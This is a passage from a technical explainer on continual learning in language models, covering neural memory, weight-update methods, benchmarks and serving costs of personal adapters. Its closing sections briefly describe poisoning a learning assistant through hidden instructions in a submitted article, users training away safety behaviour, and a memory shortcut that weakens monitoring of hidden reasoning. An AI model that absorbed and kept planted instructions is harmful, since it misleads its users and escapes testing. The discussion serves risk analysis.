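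Pan and Behrouz also compared Titan-Llama with Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and TTT-E2E, a newer test-time training method. Those three found a hidden passkey almost every time at 8,000 tokens, about half the time at 16,000 and about a quarter of the time at 32,000, as we would expect if they could find it only in the last 8,000 tokens. Titan-Llama scored 100% at all three lengths.

However, most of Titan-Llama's layers still attend to the whole text and keep a full KV cache, which probably explains much of its lead and limits the savings. The model generated each token in about 69% of the time full attention took, and it used 24% less memory during generation in the configurations tested. When the later layers were also limited to nearby text, accuracy fell to 35.2% on QuALITY and 32.3% on LongHealth. Neural memory has so far worked better as a supplement to attention than as a replacement. Ali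 Behrouz is also an author of all three papers that introduced these designs, so there is little independent evidence.

### Keeping the memory after the session

None of these designs automatically keeps its memory of the editor until the next morning. Behrouz and colleagues classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the memory has learned is lost when the context ends. A provider could save the memory's weights at the end of each day and reload them, but the memory would have to stay useful through months of updates, which is much harder than finding a number in one long text.

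Personal memories are also expensive to serve. A provider can normally process many users' requests together because they all use the same weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* notes that separate memories for each user would undermine this, especially for Hope, where almost all the parameters can change. Gabe Goodhart of IBM adds that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, which makes it harder to secure and trust. Goodhart also doesn't think Hope has solved the problem of forgetting.

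*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which an AI's long-term memory consists of banks of vectors instead of text notes, and many agents working on similar tasks share some of these banks. At the magazine, one assistant could store its sense of the editor's taste as vectors, and the assistants that handle headlines and captions could use them directly. As with latent feedback, the gain would be largest for things that are hard to put into words, such as how much irony the editor tolerates in a profile.

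Titans and Hope show that a model can write to a memory of this general kind and read from it, but their memories serve a single stream of text. If two assistants updated their networks separately, they would need some way to merge the updates, whereas both could add lines to the same text file. A new model would also have to learn to read the old model's vectors, and the editor could not check those vectors for mistakes.

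### Whether context and notes are enough

In February 2026, several writers argued that assistants can do without such inventions. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, expected skills and context to solve most of continual learning, and this to be clear within the year. Mowshowitz mainly argued that new models arrive every few months, so each new model must relearn anything the previous one learned in its weights, or the user has to stay one model behind.

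Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, says that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 looks through earlier projects on the same computer at the start of a complex new one. It might find that a dataset needed an unusual preparation step two months ago, and plan for that step this time. Ball considers this a kind of on-the-job learning that required no breakthrough.

The economist Samuel Hammond argued that the KV cache changes how a model responds to its next input, so the model behaves as if its weights had changed. In simple cases, a single attention layer can do the equivalent of one training step. Hammond expected developers to try to convert the cache into small weight changes at the end of a session, but saw limited benefit in this while better models keep coming out.

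The usual reply is that stored facts differ from practised skill. An assistant might have notes containing every sentence of a good book on editing and still lack the skill that a person may keep after forgetting the text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that in-context learning probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could create new ones. Even *Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes that notes only supply information and that real gains in intelligence must wait for the next model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", according to Transformer.

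Ball's example is a fact, which notes store well, so it is weak evidence about skill. Hammond's argument is stronger, because a context can contain examples as well as rules. A hundred passages before and after editing, at 1,000 tokens per pair, take up a tenth of a one-million-token window, and a good model could infer a lot about the editor's taste from them without any written rules. The disagreement is about what happens as more examples accumulate. A thousand pairs would fill the window, and an assistant that relied on context would then have to drop old examples to add new ones, while one that learned in its weights might keep improving.

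Finding hidden numbers in filler text doesn't test this. The closest experiment is in *Nested Learning*, where models had to learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary Llama model handled either language alone but did far worse after studying both in sequence. Hope, with three additional levels of memory, almost matched the ordinary model's single-language results. This supports the reply, since translation is a skill and context alone was not enough. But the experiment used a small model, and a frontier model might handle both languages from context.

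Notes and examples are already a practical way to give an assistant the preferences that the editor can state or illustrate. Memory in the weights would have to capture enough of the editor's other preferences to justify its cost before a new model replaces the current one. If the replacement comes after four months, the assistant can keep its notes but will probably lose what it learned in its weights.

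## Updating a model's weights while it is in use

The magazine editor's assistant from the previous section has to reread its notes and examples in every new session. To keep a skill without rereading them, it would have to update its weights as the editor makes corrections.

### What counts as continual learning

A model learns continually if it meets three conditions:

- it makes lasting updates during use
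- it gains new abilities from them efficiently
- it doesn't suffer catastrophic forgetting, so its old abilities survive

The word "lasting" excludes much that looks like learning. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, points out that searching through many sampled answers can improve a single response but usually leaves the system unchanged. A Titans-style memory that disappears at the end of the session also makes no lasting change.

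Monthly retraining on users' conversations makes lasting changes to a model, but not while it is in use. If an editor objects to a draft's opening on the 2nd of the month, the assistant keeps making the same mistake until the next version arrives. More frequent retraining shortens this delay. In *AI 2027*, the leading model gets new weights every day by early 2027, which comes close to learning during use.

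A personal adapter, a small set of weights added to a model for one user, is an example of updating weights during use if the software keeps training it on that user's corrections. If someone trains it once on old drafts and then freezes it, the result is an ordinary fine-tuned model.

Skill files are the hardest case, because none of the three conditions mentions weights. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark, describes a learning step as

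(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for anything the agent saves outside them, e for its experience and U for the update. A change to either θ or s counts. A skill file lasts, is easy to write and overwrites nothing in the network, so the only doubt is whether it gives the model an ability or just a reminder. One could test this by comparing copies of the model with and without the file on tasks that the file doesn't spell out. If the copy with the file does better, it is reasonable to call this continual learning, even though the network is unchanged.

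### Why a new lesson damages an old one

Consider a model with two weights that computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. The model has learned this with w₁ = w₂ = 1. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0, but the model outputs 1. The squared error is 1, and its gradient is 2 for w₁ and 0 for w₂, because the second input is zero. One training step of size 0.25 gives

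w₁ = 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, w₂ = 1

The output for B falls to 0.5, which is better. The output for A falls from 2 to 1.5, although nothing about A has changed. Further steps bring w₁ to 0, which solves B and leaves A with an output of 1.

The weights w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2 would solve both tasks, but training on B alone can't reach them because it never changes w₂. Similarly, a large network probably has weights that would handle most new tasks along with the old ones, but they are hard to find by training only on new data.

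Researchers measure forgetting by testing the model on every earlier task after each new one. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses a standard formula for K tasks:

backward transfer = 1/(K − 1) × Σ (R_K,k − R_k,k), summed over tasks 1 to K − 1

R_k,k is the model's accuracy on task k just after learning it, and R_K,k is its accuracy on the same task after learning all K tasks. If a model scores 80% on a task just after learning it and 50% at the end, after learning two more tasks, that task contributes −30 points.

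### Replay, penalties and adapters

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight model, the error on A then pushes w₂ up while the error on B pushes w₁ down, and training ends at the weights that solve both. AI companies use this method, according to Transformer. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* that a model would have to rehearse more and more material as it gained experience. Current models also go through several rounds of training, which makes it harder to decide what to rehearse.

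Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, replaces the old examples with a penalty:

loss = L_B + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the error on the new task, wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. In the example, A depends equally on both weights. With λFᵢ/2 = 1, training ends at w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 1, where both outputs are wrong by 0.5. The penalty applies to each weight separately, so it discourages raising w₂ even though that would make up for lowering w₁.

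Other methods adjust each update to meet a protective constraint, but the updates can still add up to severe damage. In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026), a study of two models, all 8,192 updates met the constraint, yet the Mistral model kept only about 4% of the answers it had previously learned.

Adapters leave the original weights alone. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix:

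W′ = W + BA

For a matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 numbers and a thickness of 16, the matrices B and A together contain about 262,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. Switching the adapter off restores the old model exactly. In the two-weight example, an adapter that subtracts 1 from w₁ solves task B. If the software switches the adapter on only for task B, the model handles both tasks, but if the adapter stays on, the model fails task A as before. An adapter therefore prevents forgetting only if something decides correctly when to use it. Lin and colleagues also cite evidence that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning.

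### Changing only a few memory slots

Lin and colleagues looked for weights that a model could change without affecting much else. They replaced one of the 22 feed-forward blocks in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer of a million slots, each with a trained key and value. For each token, the layer does four lookups, each of which finds the 32 slots whose keys match best, and combines their values.

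Training every slot that a new fact touches still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score borrowed from document search:

score = (slot's share of lookups in this batch) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a background sample, here 1,000, and n is how many of them use the slot. A slot that accounts for 5% of the lookups but appears in all 1,000 background batches scores 0.05 × log 1 = 0. A slot that accounts for 1% but appears in only nine scores 0.01 × log 100.1 ≈ 0.046. Training changes only the values of the highest-scoring slots, 500 at a time in the main test.

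The model then learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general-knowledge questions used to measure forgetting, fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse updates. Sparse updates taught the new facts at least as well as the other two methods. A second test with 1,824 Wikipedia passages gave similar results. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models. Sparse updates again caused little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the model little and badly damaged its mathematical reasoning.

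These are good results for facts. It is less clear that a few hundred slots could hold a skill such as editing, which probably depends on how a network processes text in many layers.

### Learning from the model's own answers

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's answers word for word, even where the model would have phrased the same content differently. Many of the resulting changes to the model are unrelated to the new skill. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) avoid this with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT).

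Suppose the editor has corrected an opening. The software runs the model in two ways. As the student, it sees only the original draft and writes its own edit. As the teacher, it also sees the editor's version, and it assigns a probability to each token the student wrote. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing

loss = average of log[π(y | x) / π(y | x, c)]

Here x is the draft, c the editor's version, y the student's edit, and π the probability the model gives to y. The loss reaches zero when seeing the editor's version no longer makes a difference. (In practice, the researchers got the best results with a reversed form of this comparison.)

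On a test of choosing software tools, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems alone and all of them when shown an example. The teacher also stayed close to the original model, differing from it by 0.68 on a standard measure of the distance between two sets of probabilities, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

When the model was trained on scientific questions, tool use and medical questions in turn, it kept its earlier skills with SDFT, but with supervised fine-tuning it lost each skill once training on the next began. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that some loss of general ability remains. They also taught the model about natural disasters from 2025, which its training data didn't cover.

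| Accuracy in % | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 |
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| SDFT | 89 | 98 |
| Right article supplied in the context | 91 | 100 |

The indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, test whether the model can use what it learned. SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from its context. On the scientific questions, SDFT scored lower than supervised fine-tuning with a three-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with a seven-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model. This trend is encouraging for frontier models, which are far larger.

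*Learning without Overwriting* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the difference. In its simplified model of reasoning, supervised fine-tuning drives the probability of old correct solutions towards zero if they conflict with the new task, while self-distillation changes only a small part of the network of reasoning steps.

Preserving old knowledge becomes a drawback when the old knowledge is wrong. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B. One was a variant of SDFT whose teacher is the model as it was before the current task and sees no example. Only this variant finished a series of three unrelated tasks with every score at or above its starting level. But when it was used to teach the model facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, the model's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The reinforcement learning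 algorithm GRPO updated the facts with less damage. The original SDFT might do better, since its teacher would see the new fact.

### Training data the model writes itself

The methods so far rely on people to choose the training data and settings. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained models to do this themselves. Their system, SEAL, has two loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", for example a list of the passage's implications. Fine-tuning on the self-edit then produces new weights:

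θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit)

The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce self-edits like the most successful ones.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Its accuracy was 39.7% with self-edits it wrote before reinforcement learning, 46.3% with text written by the much larger GPT-4.1, and 47.0% with SEAL. In another test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model chose its own training settings for a few easy ARC puzzles. SEAL's choices led to a correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before reinforcement learning.

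SEAL has no protection against forgetting, and accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined as the model learned new ones. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds because each test requires fine-tuning a model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage require 500 tests, which take about four to six hours if run one after another.

| Method | Model | What it learned | Gain | Forgetting |
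|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse updates, by Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion parameters | 1,000 facts | at least as good as full fine-tuning | separate test score down 11%, against 89% |
| SDFT, by Shenfeld and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | three skills in turn | better than supervised fine-tuning | earlier skills kept, some general loss |
| SDFT variant, in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* | Qwen3-8B | changed facts | struggled to learn them | score on unchanged facts halved |
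| SEAL, by Zweiger and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | single passages | 32.7% to 47.0% | gradual decline over many updates |

None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and the tests cover at most a few thousand updates. An assistant that learned from every correction for a year would need more updates than that.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also keep its old abilities but become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024 Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* that networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually lost plasticity, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

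One cause is that units can stop learning. Some units output zero whenever their input is negative. If training pushes such a unit so far that its input is negative for every example, its output and gradient are always zero, and ordinary training can't bring it back. Units like this accumulate over thousands of tasks. Weights also tend to grow, which makes each update relatively smaller.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds a step to normal training. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of each unit's usefulness, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights. At regular intervals it resets a small fraction of the least useful units. They get new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero, so the reset doesn't add noise to the network's output. The algorithm then exempts these units from resets for a while, because their zero outgoing weights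 would otherwise make them the first to be reset again.

The experiments used image recognition and simulated control tasks, so it is unclear how soon a large language model would run into the problem. Resetting a rarely active unit could also make the model forget a fact it rarely needs.

### Learning much from few examples

A model that never forgot anything would still learn poorly if it needed 1,000 corrections to pick up one preference. Language models learn much less efficiently through their weights than from their context. In the experiment on natural disasters, Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of the direct questions correctly with the right article in its context, but only 9% after training on the articles. Fine-tuning worked only after the researchers converted the articles into question-and-answer text about five times as long. Lin and colleagues likewise filled each batch of 64 with paraphrases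 of a single fact.

SDFT and SEAL both use the model's understanding of its context to produce a better training signal for its weights, which makes them efficient but also limits them. SDFT teaches a model to do without an example what it can already do with one in its context, so it is weak evidence that learning in weights would create abilities that context cannot. However, the teacher is the same model with the example in its context, and it may improve as the model trains.

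In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance measured how quickly agents improve with experience, over 12 hours on 134 tasks. Average performance closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the estimated ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how gradual the rise is. Claude Opus 4.8 had a ceiling of 55% and got halfway in 0.8 hours. GLM 5.1, a Chinese model, had a higher ceiling of 63% but took 4.8 hours to get halfway. The formula therefore gives 51% for Claude and 38% for GLM after 12 hours. Performance may also rise because an agent has had more time to work, so the curves don't isolate the effect of learning.

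### Judging an attempt without a grader

Learning from experience requires knowing which attempts went well. A programming agent can run tests, but much other work has no such check. If a model edits a draft and the editor publishes it without comment, the edit may have been good, or the deadline may have been close.

One option is test-time reinforcement learning, which the survey *Continual Learning in Transition* describes as getting its training signal from the model's own sampled answers. In a simple version, the model attempts a problem eight times, and the most common answer is treated as correct. If five attempts give 408 and three give 398, the five are rewarded. This works if the model is usually right. Otherwise, it reinforces the model's mistakes.

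How much the model can learn depends on how accurately its attempts are judged. Suppose a grader judges good and bad attempts correctly with probability p. A good attempt gets a reward with probability p and a bad one with probability 1 − p, a difference of 2p − 1. At 90% accuracy the difference is 0.8, and at 60% it is 0.2. At 50% it is zero, so the rewards don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones.

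In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict from a company's annual report whether its shares would rise over the next 30 days. Share prices depend on much else, so a sensible reading of the report often leads to a wrong prediction. With this weak signal, the model trained with GRPO became less accurate on both past and future years, although GRPO had handled the changed facts well.

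Systematic errors in judgement are worse than random ones, because training pushes the model towards whatever those errors favour. If a model's own judgement slightly favours longer edits, thousands of updates could teach it to write long edits. A good judge therefore has to stay accurate while the model is being trained to score well with it.

SEAL avoids the problem because every passage in its training comes with questions and answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. That might work for facts, since the passage contains the answers, but it doesn't contain the answers for matters such as an editor's taste. Bing Liu, a computer scientist and author of a textbook on continual learning, told the newsletter Transformer that a system would also have to collect its own training data and work out what problem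 it was trying to solve. According to the article, nobody had yet demonstrated this.

### How benchmarks measure learning

A high score late in a series of tasks may only show that the model was good to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem. They define

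normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60 = 25%.

The benchmark has six series of problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic names and inconsistent price formats. It scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

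| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0 (retrieves stored memories) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE (keeps a playbook) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |

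Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is a little too strong, since Mem0 matched the full history with the same model. But the dedicated systems rarely helped, and agents often stuck to early mistakes despite feedback. In *SCLATE*, Jung, Salekin and colleagues (2026) at Apple tested ten models on seven benchmarks and similarly found that added memory systems did not reliably beat the memory already built into an agent's software.

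The order of the tasks matters too. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares series built so that later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones with series that don't guarantee any overlap. Differences between memory designs were clear in the series built for reuse but barely visible in the others. On unrelated tasks, memories often helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

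*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, reports more recent scores on 120 professional projects with five linked assignments each. In one project, an engineer compares two versions of a chip design, then uses the resulting list of fixes to diagnose a fault, repair the design, check its security and write a notice to customers. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the projects, even with feedback and a second try. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2% of the assignments.

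These results can't be compared directly with the gains in *Continual Learning Bench*, because the exam's headline score doesn't subtract what the model could do without experience. The grading is also strict, since a submission must meet all of an assignment's criteria, which number about 27 on average. A system that met each criterion independently with 98% probability would pass only 58% of the time. Failing one assignment also counts as failing all the later ones in the project.

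Other tests suggest that current agents learn from experience, but unreliably. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found little evidence that models improve by repeatedly playing the complex game Earthborne Rangers. In *ContinualSkillBench*, agents that worked through 100 linked tasks in order generally did better, but the gain depended heavily on the model and the subject.

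Neither the exam nor *Continual Learning Bench* tested a system that updates its weights, so their scores show how much room there is for improvement but not whether updating weights would help.

### Released models in 2026

By December 2026, probably no frontier developer had released a model that learns from use by updating its weights, but the evidence is indirect. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* stated in the first half of the year that no frontier model could do this. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* said that current agent products such as Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex rely on predefined procedures for saving memories and skills, and it kept the weights fixed in all 17 configurations it tested. Neither source covers releases in the last weeks of the year or what companies run internally.

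The commercial product closest to updating weights during use is fine-tuning for business customers. Google's Vertex AI, for example, lets them train LoRA adapters for Gemini models. The customer chooses the data and starts the training, so the adapter doesn't learn from use unless the customer builds a system that keeps retraining it. Such a system would still need protection against forgetting and a reliable way to tell good work from bad.

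## Getting a new method into a frontier model

Most of the methods described so far have worked only in small models running on research software. Before a frontier developer sells a product that uses one, it has to show that the gain holds at larger scale, retune its training recipe, and either pretrain a new model or convert an existing one. It then has to adapt reinforcement learning, rewrite the software that serves users, and test the result.

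| Step | Looping | Latent feedback | Neural memory | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger scale | tests up to 54 billion parameters | up to about 4 billion | up to about 1.3 billion | up to 14 billion |
| Training recipe | number of passes, learning rate | when to add extra passes | how fast the memory changes | update size, protection against forgetting |
| Pretraining | new model or conversion | new model or conversion | new model or added parts | not needed |
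| Reinforcement learning | works with fixed numbers of passes | needs saved vectors or a substitute probability | has to track a changing memory | needs a reliable judge during use |
| Inference software | more computation and cache per token | drafting several tokens ahead gets harder | a separate memory for each user | separate weights for each user |
| Testing and release | once per version | once per version | also after long use | after updates |

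### Larger scale and a new recipe

Testing every idea at full size is too expensive, so developers train a series of smaller models and extrapolate. *SMELT* did this for looping with four model sizes and six training lengths, though its projection to larger budgets remained uncertain.

Small tests can also miss gains that appear in larger models. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, gives the example of Mixture-of-Recursions, which varies the number of passes per token. It did worse than an ordinary transformer at 135 million parameters, but in larger models it matched the ordinary transformer and often did better. A laboratory that had tested only the smallest size would have dropped it. CODI, by contrast, fell further behind written reasoning as models grew.

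A new design also needs its own training settings. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), the paper on Ouro, reports that the team halved the number of passes when training became unstable, and also doubled the amount of text per training step. Looped models needed lower learning rates than ordinary models of the same size, but the team lacked the resources for a thorough search for the best rate. Similar instability midway through a frontier training run would waste far more computation.

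### A new model or a converted one

Weight updates can start from a finished model. The other three methods change the network itself, so a developer either pretrains a new model or converts an existing one. Conversion takes much less compute if it works.

The evidence on converting existing models to use loops is mixed. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* reports better results with a loop from the start, but *UpLoop* (2026) found the opposite at 370 million parameters. Building up the loop in stages gave a prediction error of 2.74, while looping from scratch gave 2.76 and took 20% more computation. A different paper with the same short name, *UpLoop* (2026), converted Qwen3-4B by fine-tuning it on only about 13 billion tokens. The converted model averaged 58.1% on 20 benchmarks with three passes, compared with 51.9% for a version without loops.

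NVIDIA has tried conversion with more data. In *Dory1.0-4B*, Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026) pretrained a four-billion-parameter model without loops on 4.5 trillion tokens. They then looped its middle 40 layers and trained it on another 1.5 trillion tokens, choosing at random between one and four passes through the loop. The finished model averaged 35.2 on 12 benchmarks with one pass, 39.7 with two and 40.6 with four. They didn't train a comparison model with loops from the start, so we don't know how much, if at all, converting late lowered the scores.

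Developers can also add latent feedback and neural memory late in training, as Cai and colleagues showed with Qwen3.5-4B and Pan and Behrouz showed with Llama. A developer can therefore spend most of its pretraining budget on a design it trusts and decide afterwards whether to add the new part. A promising method is then less likely to have to wait for the next full pretraining run.

### Rebuilding reinforcement learning

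In reinforcement learning, a model generates a huge number of attempts. Developers speed this up with inference engines such as vLLM, which run every token through the same fixed sequence of layers. Ouro can stop after fewer passes on easy tokens, which these engines couldn't handle. Its developers first ran all four passes for every token and worked out afterwards where the model would have stopped, but then the training no longer matched how the model had produced its text. Next they fixed the number of passes at four. Training ran normally but didn't improve the model, so the engine can't have been the only problem. The team suspected that such small models had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning.

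*Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (February 2026) reported that standard reinforcement learning had still not substantially improved models that reason in hidden states. *LoopRPT* (2026) attributed this difficulty partly to the fact that standard methods score the written tokens, while a looped model does some of its reasoning between them.

Fishman and colleagues worked around the engine problem by running four groups of workers, each with a fixed number of passes. Their software tended to send harder problems to the workers with more passes. This raised the four-pass score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, to 21.4%, from 14.0% when problems were assigned at random. This method came about a year after Ouro's failed attempts.

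The other methods need different changes. Latent feedback requires the saved vectors or substitute probabilities described earlier. A neural memory changes while the model writes, so the training software has to reproduce its contents at each point of an attempt. With learning in use, all the training happens in the product, where there is often no reliable grader.

### Rewriting the inference software

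A looped model can be slow simply because the software that runs it was designed for other models. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?*, studied an open-source engine running Ouro and Huginn. They first combined all of a token's loops into one instruction to the chip, but this did not change Ouro's speed with a single user.

Ouro was slow mainly because the GPU ran 5,689 small programs, called kernels, for each token. Merging many of them made Ouro 1.11 to 1.59 times as fast. But the first merged kernels rounded numbers slightly differently. After 96 layer computations, those differences changed some answers to math problems, so the researchers had to reproduce the original rounding exactly.

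The engine also reserved 256 cache slots per token for Huginn, 124 of which the model never used, so fewer users fitted into memory. The same layout prevented the engine from reusing the cache when two requests began with the same text. Together, Lu and colleagues' changes made Huginn 1.77 to 3.16 times as fast. Much of the slowness of looped models may therefore come from immature software rather than the loops.

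The cache still takes a lot of memory. According to *LoopKV* (2026), Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model stores 768 KiB per token, 2.4 times as much as the 80-layer model in the section on memory. This is partly because Ouro doesn't use a common method for sharing keys and values between attention heads. *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (2026) proposes using fewer passes to read the prompt than to write the answer, which saves computation.

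Fishman and colleagues keep only the keys and values from the last pass, so the cache stays the same size however many times the model loops. Benchmark scores changed by between −2.1 and +0.4 points. However, this is the risky shortcut described in the section on looping. With four passes through 40 layers, it lets each token lengthen the hidden chain by up to 120 layer computations. The model learned to predict text without the shortcut, so it probably makes little use of it. But a company could adopt the shortcut just to save memory and lose the limit on serial depth, along with some of its ability to monitor the model's reasoning.

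Extra passes can partly offset their added computation by shortening the model's output. On four agentic benchmarks, Dory generated 1.3 to 2.5 times fewer tokens with four passes than with one. Two passes brought a large part of the improvement and, by the researchers' estimate, took only 3–25% more computation per task than one.

Latent feedback conflicts with a widely used way of speeding up generation, in which a faster model drafts several tokens and the full model checks them all at once. Dory can do both jobs itself, drafting with one pass and checking with four, which makes it generate 1.37–1.71 times as fast as it normally does with four passes. With latent feedback, checking a drafted token would require the top hidden state of the token before it, so the model could no longer check all the drafted tokens in parallel without approximation.

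### A million personal adapters

Suppose a provider gives each user of a trillion-parameter model an adapter containing 0.1% to 1% as many weights as the model, at two bytes per weight:

adapter size = 10¹² × (0.001 to 0.01) × 2 bytes = 2 to 20 GB

Adapters for a million users would take up 2 to 20 petabytes. Disks can hold that much, but an adapter has to be in a chip's fast memory when the model runs. If 1% of the users are active at once, their adapters take up 20 to 200 TB, which would fill the memory of 250 to 2,500 chips with 80 GB each.

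Separate adapters also make it harder to process requests together. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) explains that one matrix multiplication can apply the shared weights to every request in a batch, but it can't apply a different adapter to each. For a batch of 256 users, the chips read the base model's 2 TB of weights once per step. Reading a separate adapter of 2 to 20 GB for each user raises the total to between 2.5 and 7.1 TB. Memory reads usually limit the speed of generation, so with the largest adapters each token could take about 3.6 times as long. This is a rough upper estimate for a mixture-of-experts model, because each token needs only the parts of its adapter that belong to the experts it uses.

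*LoRazor* (2026) found that each step for a batch of 256 requests took longer the more different adapters the batch contained. Part of the extra time was wasted because, for each adapter, the software set aside work for all 256 requests. Removing this waste cut the time spent on 128 adapters by about 28%.

Real adapters can also be larger than 1% of the model's size. In *InfiniLoRA*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2026) list a 6.18 GB adapter for Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of the model's size. It is that large because each of the model's many experts gets its own added weights. They also tested a service with 256 adapters of 1.69 GB each. When only a small share of the adapters fitted into memory, the slowest 5% of requests waited up to hundreds of seconds for their first token, against a target of a quarter of a second. Moving the adapters to separate servers roughly tripled the number of requests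 the system could handle within its targets. In that test, a few popular adapters received most of the requests. Personal adapters would spread requests more evenly, so keeping the popular ones in memory would help less.

Much smaller adapters would solve most of this. *Scute* (2026) uses types of adapter that take up only a few megabytes and serves 1,024 customers from a single workstation GPU. At 5 MB each, a million adapters would need 5 TB. It is unclear whether so few weights could hold a year of an editor's corrections.

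A provider could also give one adapter to a whole company. If 256 agents at the editor's publisher shared an adapter, the chips would read it once per step for all of them. So shared adapters for businesses look easier to offer than personal ones, and updates shared by all users would cost the least to run.

### Testing a model that keeps changing

For a model with fixed weights, the developer tests one version and releases that same version to everyone. The Decoder's *OpenAI is reportedly building Astra* said that Astra would probably be the first model to undergo a planned US government review before release. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a staged launch that began with limited access for corporate customers. Models that use looping or latent feedback can be tested and released in the same way, although less readable reasoning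 would make the tests harder. If a model has neural memory, testers also have to check how it behaves after weeks of accumulated input.

If a model's weights change in use, people are soon using a different model from the one that was tested. A provider with a million adapters that change daily would need about 700 chips running constantly to give each adapter a one-minute check every day. Testing each one for a full day would take a million chips. Testing a random sample needs fewer chips but misses rare failures. If one adapter in 100,000 has become dangerous, a sample of 1,000 has only a 1% chance of including one.

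An attacker could also deliberately teach an assistant bad behaviour. Suppose the magazine's assistant reads a submitted article with hidden instructions to praise a certain company. An assistant with fixed weights may obey them for one session, but one that learns from its work could keep praising the company in later sessions. Users could also deliberately train away their own assistant's safety behaviour through a series of corrections that each look harmless.

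Personal adapters confine such damage to one user. An update shared by everyone could spread a planted lesson to all users, and could reveal one customer's unpublished drafts to another. Shared updates are the cheapest to serve but carry the greatest risk, and a careful provider would have to filter what goes into them, which delays the learning.

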